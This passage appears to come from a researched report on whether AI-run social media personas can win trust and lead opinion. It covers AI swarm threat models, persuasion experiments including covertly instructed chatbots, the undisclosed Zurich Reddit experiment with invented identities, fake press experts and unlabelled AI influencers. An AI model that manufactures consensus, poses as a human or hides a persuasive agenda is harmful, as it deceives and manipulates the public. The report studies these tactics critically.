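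Simulations like these are useful for finding out what follows from an assumption, but they are weak evidence about people. Savcisens and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about human behaviour. The agents have no jobs, families or memories of who gave them bad advice, and in most of these studies the network never changes. Matching real data helps only a little. Truong and colleagues reproduced the finding that false stories on Twitter spread further than true ones, but the earlier version of their model could make false stories spread as far as true ones or further, depending on the settings. The match also concerns what people shared, not what they believed.

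### AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) consider what many AI-run personas could do together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

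Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned with synthetic consensus. A swarm could introduce the same view into separate communities, in the language of each, and like its own posts so that people on both sides of a political divide seem to agree. The researchers argue that people would then adjust their opinions more to what their peers appear to think than to evidence. They add that the "wisdom of crowds", in which the combined guesses of many people beat an expert's, depends on people judging independently, and a swarm would destroy that independence while appearing to add more voices.

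How much of this has happened? Schroeder and colleagues document several precedents:

- In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.
- LLMs have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings.
- Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
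- A pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that they end up in the training data of AI models.

None of these is a swarm as the article defines it. The swarms and their effects are projections, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments act. They note in another version of the article that field experiments on information operations still show "modest, if any, attitude shifts".

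Some of the projections also have weaker support than they seem to. The article cites the simulation by Truong and colleagues for the claim that agents can enter vulnerable communities and win followers, but that simulation assumes the agents have followers. It cites the face-naming experiment for the idea that swarms could tip norms. Researchers from both studies are among the 22 who wrote the article, so it is better read as their view of what their results imply than as separate support for them.

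Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could work from the edge of a network, where mobilisation often begins, rather than the centre. This fits the threshold models, in which people with few contacts are the easiest to influence. The operator would also avoid the slow work of building a hub. But Hsiao and Christakis's simulations suggest that ideas stall at the edge for lack of reinforcement, so the operator would probably need several personas around each person they wanted to persuade.

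If AI-written posts flood people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on signs of status such as follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Attention would then concentrate on celebrities, politicians, influencers and big brands, and ordinary people would find it harder to be heard. Schroeder and colleagues are unsure whether this would be a loss for democracy, since people might also return to professional journalism. This concentration would also make new personas harder to establish and real opinion leaders more valuable to operators, so a large enough flood of personas could make the tactic less effective.

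## Can an AI-run persona win trust and pass as an expert?

To lead opinion, an AI-run persona would have to persuade people and seem worth listening to. Researchers have thoroughly tested how persuasive AI is in private conversations. There is much less evidence on whether people see artificial personas as worth listening to, and much of it comes from an unauthorised experiment on Reddit and from newspapers that quoted experts who don't seem to exist.

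### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired online participants with either a person or an AI model for a text conversation about one of ten UK policies. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the change with that of people who chatted to ChatGPT about something non-political. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person.

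The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The third group was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

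| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching narrowed the gap slightly. It let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their own earlier conversations. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from.

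The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Surprisingly, participants were hardly more likely to think a partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

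This makes it hard for a persona to pass as human in a live chat, because a person can't type 294 words in a second. Participants rated the AI as more human-like when it was slow and brief, but it lost its advantage under those conditions. This matters less for public posts, where readers can't see how long a comment took to write.

The AI also changed what people did. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who'd had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, gave about 7 pence more.

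But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations, like those people have with an opinion leader, would sustain the change.

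### A familiar assistant

People in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. Users' average trust in it rose slightly over that time, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of five.

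The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

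The researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A broader three-question scale showed a small effect of the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Part of the reason is that many users never saw the argument. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the users in the covert group had seen the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of users still never saw it. Those who did usually got a passing mention, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.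 Seeing the argument more often didn't seem to help. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for it had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Some users also noticed. On average, people in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, but their trust in it didn't measurably fall.

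Neither experiment tested a persona with standing in a community. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were strangers whom participants had no reason to remember, and the researchers warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders an audience already knows and trusts. Velez and colleagues' chatbot was familiar to users as a tool, but it had no life story or mutual friends, and users couldn't see other people taking its advice.

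The chatbot had to wait for a suitable subject, whereas a persona's operator chooses what it posts about, and its followers follow it to hear what it thinks. But followers can scroll past a post in a second, and few would spend 14 minutes arguing with its author. Mostly apolitical social media creators shifted their followers' views in the 2024 field experiment, while the mostly apolitical chatbot had almost no effect. Followers' attachment to the creators could explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

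### The r/changemyview experiment

An experiment on Reddit came closer to a real community. It took place on r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a poster's mind, the poster awards its writer a public "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich replied to posts with AI-written comments without telling the posters or the moderators.

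*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft paper, describes how software assigned each new post at random to one of three approaches. In the generic approach, an LLM saw only the post. In the personalised approach, another LLM also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community approach, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In all three approaches, the software wrote 16 replies and an LLM chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes.

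The study measured success by the share of comments that earned a delta, which was 18% for personalised comments, 17% for generic ones and 9% for the community approach, compared with 3% for ordinary members. Tailoring comments to the poster therefore added almost nothing. The personalised comments did better than 99% of individual members, and better than 98% of those with a long record of earning deltas. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments across all the accounts, or about 8%. This rate is presumably lower because the paper left out deleted posts and the larger total includes follow-up replies.

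Many of the comments were written in the voice of an invented person. The moderators' announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder also reports a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy, as well as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

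Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. They found that 43% claimed an identity, such as an ethnic group or a profession, 65% appealed to personal experience, and only 4% relied on formal qualifications. Three quarters also cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments make no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare human and AI comments in the same discussions.

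The software thus claimed personal experience far more often than qualifications. Readers can look up a lawyer's licence, but they can't verify what happened to a stranger twenty years ago, and asking for proof would be unkind. Personal experience is also one of the few kinds of competence that an opinion leader can't acquire without a body.

The high success rate has several possible explanations besides the invented identities. The researchers didn't randomise which comments claimed an identity, so posters may have awarded deltas for the arguments alone. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts, while the human average includes hasty replies. The analysis also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted. If the remaining posters were more engaged than the rest, they may have been more willing to award deltas. A delta records what someone conceded at that moment, on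 a forum where people go to have their views challenged. Nobody asked the posters again later, and most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations had disappeared within months.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an AI-run account can earn standing in a community. Jaidka and Ahmed's data cover 33 accounts that left 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so a poster would usually have met an account only once. The accounts gained more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, but the paper reports no sign that members recognised them or asked for their opinion. Posters accepted them as human, and according to the paper, no forum user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. However, Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the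 researchers came forward. So AI could pass as a credible stranger there, which is much easier than becoming a regular whose judgement other members rely on.

#### Objections and aftermath

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They argued that people on the forum had asked for counter-arguments, that telling them about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They objected above all to the psychological manipulation of people who hadn't consented and to the profiling of individual posters. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

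According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the LLM that the users it was profiling had given informed consent, and added that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

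Outside researchers also criticized the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, worried about whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

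The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. Their short draft still circulates without their names. Anyone can read the released comments, but the release doesn't show which of the three approaches produced each one, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

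### Choosing whom to keep

An opinion leader also needs people to keep listening. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this in a small artificial network with 1,265 participants around the 2024 US election. In each of three rounds, people rated how much they believed a true or false political statement and gave a reason. They then saw three other responses and could change their rating. Some participants saw only responses from other people, while the rest saw two from people and one from an LLM. The LLM had been given the right answer, drew on a database of more than 70,000 news articles, and wrote in a style chosen to suit each person. Finally, participants looked at six responses, including the LLM's, and picked three whose authors they wanted to follow.

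Of the participants who had an LLM in their network, 70.2% followed it at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds. Participants had to pick half of the accounts they saw, so if they had picked at random, 87.5% would have followed the LLM at least once (1 − 0.5³) and 12.5% would have followed it every time. Instead, about 38% followed it every time and 30% never did, so some people took to it and others avoided it. Averaged over the three rounds, between 49% and 60% followed it, which makes the LLM at most somewhat more popular than a random account. Habit may explain part of the loyalty, as people could simply keep the accounts they already followed.

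The LLM did influence beliefs. Participants who saw its responses moved 0.35 points towards the truth on the five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for the others. The people they chose to follow also gave more accurate answers, even when the LLM was excluded from the calculation. Proma and colleagues take this as evidence that an LLM can reshape the network around it.

When asked afterwards, 51% of participants with an LLM in their network thought they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% of those without one. All participants knew from the start that they might encounter a bot. Their suspicion doesn't seem to have reduced the LLM's influence, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure the effect of suspicion.

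These results may not hold for a persona that spreads falsehoods, because the LLM was right every time. A person who was right every time would probably win followers as well. Proma and colleagues think a malicious version could work the same way, but they didn't build one. Participants also had no stake in the choice beyond the next few minutes.

### Invented experts and journalists

People in an experiment have little reason to check who they are dealing with, but editors are supposed to. The trade publication Press Gazette has spent much of the past two years finding experts quoted in British newspapers who don't appear to exist. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 of them, who together appeared more than 1,000 times in newspapers and magazines and on news sites. The list leaves out real people who exaggerated their knowledge.

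Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, followed this up by checking 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British titles that had published such material before. NeoMam, the PR agency that worked with Press Gazette, describes the method in *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press*. Its staff searched by hand for each expert on the website of the company they represented, then on trade and review sites, and finally on social media. They called an expert untraceable if they found nobody, or found someone with no sign of the claimed expertise. NeoMam puts the untraceable share at one in three for articles that came from PR material. Some of those people may be real, since a good plumber can have no online presence. One in three is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of invented experts in such articles. The researchers chose titles with a poor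 record, so the figure doesn't describe the British press as a whole.

The experts got past editors because their comments arrived ready to print. PR firms send journalists such comments, often in answer to requests that journalists post on special platforms. NeoMam points out that this format is easy for newspapers to repeat and equally easy to fake. A busy reporter can use a quote that comes with a name and a job title without any extra work, and has no obvious reason to doubt it. An expert who has appeared in one newspaper probably also looks safer to the next one. NeoMam avoided this problem by searching for evidence of the person's work instead of earlier quotes.

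The motive was mostly commercial. Communicate magazine's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (2026) links the practice to firms trying to raise their clients' search rankings, for which mentions in national newspapers are valuable. The experts' names therefore mattered less than the brands mentioned with them. People at agencies seem to have made the main decisions, so most of these synthetic personas were run by humans rather than by AI.

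In 2025 Wired, Business Insider and other outlets published articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who was probably made up. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* describes her Wired feature on couples who married in online spaces, which quoted people who had left no trace on the internet. Wired later admitted that the article hadn't gone through its normal fact-checking. Its editors grew suspicious when the writer couldn't supply the details needed for its payment system and asked for PayPal or a cheque. Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine Dispatch, also received a pitch from her, about a secret training site in an abandoned mining town. He found no evidence that the town existed and took the matter to Press Gazette.

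The motive was more obvious in a 2026 case. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Press Gazette raised doubts about whether four prolific freelancers were real. They had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost. Readers who believed the articles could have lost money, so this case is more serious than an invented expert promoting a brand.

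In all these cases, someone exposed the fake by looking for traces outside the article, such as an employer, a town or a bank account. AI can write thousands of fluent comments, but it can't easily produce people who remember working with the expert. Some editors now make these checks themselves, and Press Gazette's *AI in journalism*, a running list of cases, notes that some have caught invented journalists before publication. Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* covers other steps publishers have taken: stories withdrawn by News UK, Reach and Yahoo News, an apology from the Telegraph, and reviews of how publishers use the request platforms.

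Personas have evidently passed as experts with editors, sometimes for years. But most of their credibility came from the newspaper, since readers assume that someone has checked the people it quotes. No one has measured whether readers believed these personas, and nothing suggests that anyone went back to one for more advice, as people do with an opinion leader.

### When people know

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who didn't know, or weren't sure, that they were dealing with software. Experiments with labels suggest that whether disclosure reduces trust depends on what people are asked to do.

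Labels saying whether an AI or a human expert wrote a message hardly affect how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this result when they doubt that distrust of AI will limit its persuasiveness.

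*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 American and British participants. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Palmer and Spirling (2024) had people compare political arguments written by humans and by an LLM. The LLM's arguments did at least as well when people didn't know who had written them, but people who knew preferred the human ones.

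Suspicion of a motive may matter more than suspicion of AI. Velez and colleagues cite DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that LLMs persuade less when people think they are politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand, who found that a brief AI literacy lesson gave people some protection against AI political persuasion. Hovland and Weiss saw a similar result with distrusted sources in their experiment.

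One way to reconcile these results is to separate arguments from testimony. A study cited in a comment is just as sound after readers learn that AI wrote the comment, but a comment that begins "when I was a surrogate mother" loses its force. Disclosure should therefore do little harm to an account that mainly supplies information and a great deal to one whose authority rests on a life story. That would include many of the accounts on r/changemyview, where two thirds of the comments relied on experience. No experiment covered here has tested this directly, for instance by telling only some of a persona's followers that it is artificial.

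#### Openly artificial influencers

The closest evidence comes from studies of virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that brands hire to advertise. Sands and colleagues (2022), in *Unreal influence*, found that people were as willing to follow an AI influencer as a human one and expected to recommend it to others more often, but trusted it less. For *Authentically Fake?*, Chen Lou and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who follow virtual influencers. These followers thought the characters were good at drawing attention to a brand but poor at making them want to buy anything. They also described a weaker parasocial relationship than people usually have with human influencers.

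Both findings make sense if people follow such characters as entertainment. People can enjoy a cartoon character without wanting its advice on face cream, and an artificial character can't try the cream itself. This lack of experience should matter less for things the character can know about, such as prices or the plot of a video game. But both studies are about marketing, and Sands and colleagues asked people what they would do, not what they had done. Neither study can show whether years of familiarity would close the gap in trust.

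#### Meta's AI profiles

People can react very badly to AI personas, as Meta found. In September 2023 it launched a set of AI characters with their own profiles on Instagram and Facebook, labelled as AI managed by Meta. One of them, Liv, was described in her profile as a proud Black queer mother of two. The profiles attracted little attention until the end of 2024, when a Meta executive told the Financial Times that he expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do. Users then searched for the old profiles and found them, along with AI-generated pictures of Liv's family life.

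Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked Liv about her creators and published the chatbot's reply that none of them was Black. An LLM's statements about who built it are unreliable, so the answer may well have been made up, but it spread widely. Users also complained that they couldn't block the accounts, which Meta blamed on a bug. Within days, in early January 2025, Meta deleted the accounts, saying they were left over from an early experiment.

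The AI label didn't protect Meta from criticism, because many people objected that the company had given the software the identity of a Black queer mother, a life that nobody involved had lived. Few objected to deception about the software itself. On r/changemyview, where nobody knew about the AI, members had accepted similar invented identities and sometimes awarded them deltas. They got angry only after the moderators' announcement.

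Most of the people who complained about Liv had never followed her, so the episode doesn't show what attached followers would do. They might feel betrayed, or they might already have accepted the label. But the backlash suggests that an openly artificial persona will have trouble claiming membership of a group, since real members are likely to dispute the claim in public. Katz thought people influence others partly by embodying what a group values, and disclosure seems to damage this part of opinion leadership most.

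## Have synthetic personas built large followings?

Meta's labelled AI profiles attracted little attention until people objected to them. Some unlabelled personas have been far more popular, and one gained about a million Instagram followers in under four months. But most of the personas investigators have counted had much smaller audiences, and nobody seems to have measured whether any of them changed their followers' opinions.

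### Jessica Foster

Jessica Foster was a fictional US soldier whose Instagram account showed her with an F-22 fighter jet, on a tarmac with President Trump, and beside the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. The account had more than 50 photos and videos, more than 100,000 comments and no AI label, according to a Washington Post report that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*.

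The pictures contained many mistakes. Her insignia variously suggested that she was a staff sergeant, a Ranger school graduate or a general, and her uniform showed her first name where soldiers wear their last. The Army told the Post that it had no record of her.

Sources disagree about when the account began. The Post dates the first video to 27 November 2025, while Diaz (2026), in *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of*, says the profile went live on 14 December. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) notes the conflict and uses the earlier date. Reported follower counts range from nearly a million to more than a million. If the account had a million by 11 March 2026, when Diaz's article appeared, it took between 12 and 15 weeks to get them. Instagram removed the account later that month for violating its policies, and Meta confirmed the decision, according to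 Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*.

The political posts seem to have been a way to find customers. The account linked to a page selling pictures of feet on OnlyFans, a subscription site, and Diaz reports that tips on a single post could exceed $100. OnlyFans requires a verified person behind every account, and any AI-generated content must resemble that person.

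OnlyFans told Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026, *Briefing*) that the page belonged to a creator who had verified her identity. The page's photos appeared to show a real woman who hid her face. OnlyFans later told the Post that it had removed the page for breaking its rules, which require all creators to be verified adults. The two statements seem to conflict, but the company may have verified a real woman and then objected to her selling under an invented face. If so, some customers paid for pictures of a real person whom they took to be Foster. The operator then moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models and labels them.

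Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many of Foster's followers were real people, or how many of those believed she was real. Many commenters seemed to believe she was, while others pointed out that she was AI, but comments are a poor guide because most followers never leave one. Some people may have followed her out of curiosity after Spanish and Latin American media covered her fake pictures from a White House reception for Messi's team. According to a subheading in Diaz's article, she "duped a million patriots", but he also writes that her followers didn't much care about the visible flaws. The evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

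Foster's audience was as large as a real mega influencer's. Her engagement was also high. Her 50 or so posts drew 100,000 comments, about 2,000 each, and NDTV reports that some photos received more than 30,000 likes, or about 3% of her following. Some people changed their behaviour enough to tip her, though only the operator and the platforms know how many. There is no evidence on whether she changed anyone's opinions. People who follow a soldier because she poses with Trump probably support him already, so she would have had few minds to change.

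Foster was therefore a successful influencer, but nothing suggests that she was an opinion leader. People consult opinion leaders, and Foster may not have replied to her Instagram followers, one of whom asked her, "Why do you NEVER reply?" Paying subscribers may have had more contact with whoever wrote the messages, because the subscription page promised an answer to every one they sent.

Copies of the account appeared after Instagram removed it, NDTV reports. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined one on X, "Anna Blackwell", which seemed to reuse some of the same pictures. It was still posting on 1 November, two days before the midterm elections. X's records listed a July creation date, seven username changes and a location in Nigeria.

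### The pro-Trump avatars

In April 2026 The New York Times reported on a much larger group of smaller accounts. Its investigation, which The Star also published as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who praised Trump. None of the accounts the reporters reviewed carried an AI label. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, found nine on YouTube.

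Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, but these were the most popular. The report gives no total or average, so the typical account may have had a very small audience.

Many of the accounts clearly had a common source. In three videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all said, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." All three videos had the same ungrammatical caption. At least 13 accounts had the same bio, and some characters appeared on several accounts. One account's avatar changed appearance six times across 37 videos. The co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated the cost at $1 to $3 per post, so those 37 videos would have cost $37 to $111.

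It isn't clear who ran the accounts. Experts told the Times that the operators could be a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation or someone running an experiment, and the Republican National Committee said it wasn't involved. TikTok reviewed all 304, said it had found "zero indication of covert influence operations", and concluded that spammers were chasing engagement. The company can see account data that outsiders can't, but it also has an interest in finding no influence operation. Daniel Schiff, co-director of the Purdue lab, gave some support to the commercial explanation in *Fervent and fake* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, where he said that many of the political AI influencers use politics "as a means rather than an end". One of them linked to a shop selling MAGA artwork for up to $500.

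These accounts come closest to ordinary voices in a crowd. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, said they gave "an illusion of a consensus". Whether the illusion worked depends on how many of the accounts each viewer saw, which nobody has reported, and on whether viewers who saw several noticed the shared script. Comments suggested that many users took the avatars for real people, but the researchers warned that bots may have inflated the engagement. No one measured viewers' opinions or votes.

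Trump shared a video of one avatar, a platinum blonde who made unfounded claims about Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. Her account had more than 51,000 TikTok followers when the Times reported on it. Some of them may have found her through Trump, so the count doesn't show how many she gained on her own. The episode is better evidence that a real leader can widen a persona's audience, since his repost showed her to people she couldn't have reached otherwise. It's unclear whether Trump knew that she was artificial.

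No later count of the group seems to have appeared before the midterms. In May, AFP still referred to "hundreds" of such influencers and to "numerous" accounts that Purdue was tracking. In October, *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) described content mills making thousands of patriotic videos of soldiers for Facebook during the war with Iran. Because one persona can appear in hundreds of videos, that figure can't show whether the number of personas grew or shrank after TikTok began removing the accounts.

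### Other politics and other countries

Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network. AFP mentions anti-Trump AI accounts as competitors, but its example, a Facebook page with pictures of Trump on a tricycle, is satire and doesn't involve an invented person.

KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* interviews "Sam", a 22-year-old medical student in India who created Emily Hart, a fictional nurse and Trump supporter, in January 2026. He says the account took three weeks to gain its first 1,000 Instagram followers and one more week to reach about 15,000. He also says it had 20 million views, but he designed some clips to be replayed, so one viewer could count several times. He says he then tried a liberal persona, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring, but commenters called it AI slop and it failed.

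Sam's explanation is that Trump supporters are easier to fool. But he tried only one liberal persona, and Ej Dickson, the Wired reporter who first wrote about him, thought it was less developed than Hart. She also pointed out that the MAGA movement has a much stronger visual style online, which makes it easier to imitate. There may also be few left-leaning personas because operators tend to copy a formula that has already worked.

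Hart also depended on human work. Google's Gemini made the pictures, suggested her name and apparently recommended the MAGA angle, but Sam ran the account and spent up to an hour a day making content. None of the large accounts described here is known to be run by AI.

Brazil has had a more openly political case in Dona Maria, a persona of an elderly Black woman who complains angrily about food prices and President Lula. Dias (2026) explains in *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* that a 37-year-old Uber driver created her with Google's tools for about $4 per video. One video had more than eight million views and 20,000 comments, and at least 12 had more than a million views. Her Instagram posts got as much engagement as those of popular politicians. An estimate that she reached 100 million people probably counts many people more than once, since that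 would be nearly half the country.

Dona Maria's appeal depends on what Katz called "who one is". Older Black women mostly support Lula, so criticism of him from someone who appears to be one of them may carry more weight than the same words from a politician. That makes her a more plausible attempt at persuasion than Foster. But she is still an influencer, and neither the view counts nor the comments show how many Lula supporters watched or changed their minds.

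Her creator denies having an electoral purpose. He earns about $200 a month from Instagram and sells a course on making AI videos. In April 2026 three parties in Lula's coalition asked Brazil's electoral court to suspend the profile, and right-wing outlets responded with an "exclusive interview" with the character. People who know a persona is fictional can evidently still find her useful as a symbol. Pro-Lula pages made their own version of Dona Maria, who says she was deceived and now supports the president. One video of this version had only about 2,000 likes when Dias wrote in May.

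Other Brazilian cases from the same election mostly involved many personas at once. Bortolon (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, reports 7.4 million TikTok views for videos in which AI-generated voters announced whom they would vote for. Gullino (2026), in *Justiça Eleitoral barra personagem criada por IA*, reports that a regional court ordered the removal of a post in which an AI-generated grandmother recommended a candidate. In October the national electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to investigate 255 Instagram profiles that it suspected of using AI to promote Flávio Bolsonaro and attack Lula, according to Meio News' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta apurar 255 perfis de IA* (2026). The 255 profiles are not confirmed personas.

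Some Brazilian operators took no political side. *Mulheres de IA na política* (Toledo, 2026), a BBC investigation, found a network of fake profiles that exploited enthusiasm for both Lula and Bolsonaro to sell intimate videos. This is perhaps the clearest sign that political content can be a way to attract customers. Iran's case follows a similar formula, with hundreds of AI-generated videos showing female soldiers and pilots cheering on the country's military, although Iran bans women from combat roles.

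Accounts can draw many views with few followers, as a network aimed at Canadians shows. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that altered videos of real influencers to change what they said. These are deepfakes, not synthetic personas, but they are a useful comparison because the report gives figures for both followers and views. Most of the network's TikTok followers, about 30,500, had registered in Canada or the United States, so its 257 TikTok accounts had at most about 61,000 followers, an average of between 120 and 240 each. Yet the network's 3,201 videos received 22.1 million plays in three months, or nearly 7,000 per video.

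Most of those plays must have come from people who didn't follow the accounts, presumably because the platforms recommended the videos to them. Recommendations can bring a new persona viewers before it has followers, but the platform can stop recommending it. Notebookcheck reports that Instagram has started to withhold recommendations from accounts it identifies as unlabelled AI personas.

### Openly artificial influencers

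Labelled characters have also built large audiences, though the ones described here are much smaller than Foster's. The Australian university UTS (2025) reports 238,000 Instagram followers for Shudu, a computer-generated fashion model whose creator tags her posts as AI art. She has appeared in *Vogue* and *Elle*, and in work with the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Aitana López has an audience of similar size.

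At least one of these characters gets very little response. Kolsquare, an influencer marketing company, lists the Indian virtual influencer Naina Avtr as having 340,000 followers and an engagement rate of 0.04%, which would be about 136 reactions per post. Kolsquare sells services to advertisers, but a commercial bias would more likely push the figure up than down. Naina had no brand collaborations in the six months to November 2026. She has about a third as many followers as Foster had, but Foster's most popular photos got more than 200 times as many reactions as Naina's average post. Part of that gap comes from comparing Foster's best posts with Naina's typical ones.

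These characters are openly synthetic influencers. Their audience figures are easier to interpret because followers could have known the characters were synthetic.

### How unusual is a million followers?

Investigators have published audience totals for several groups of personas. Dividing each total by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how audience size varies between groups. The figures are approximate, and some groups may overlap.

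| Accounts | Number | Total followers | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Foster | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
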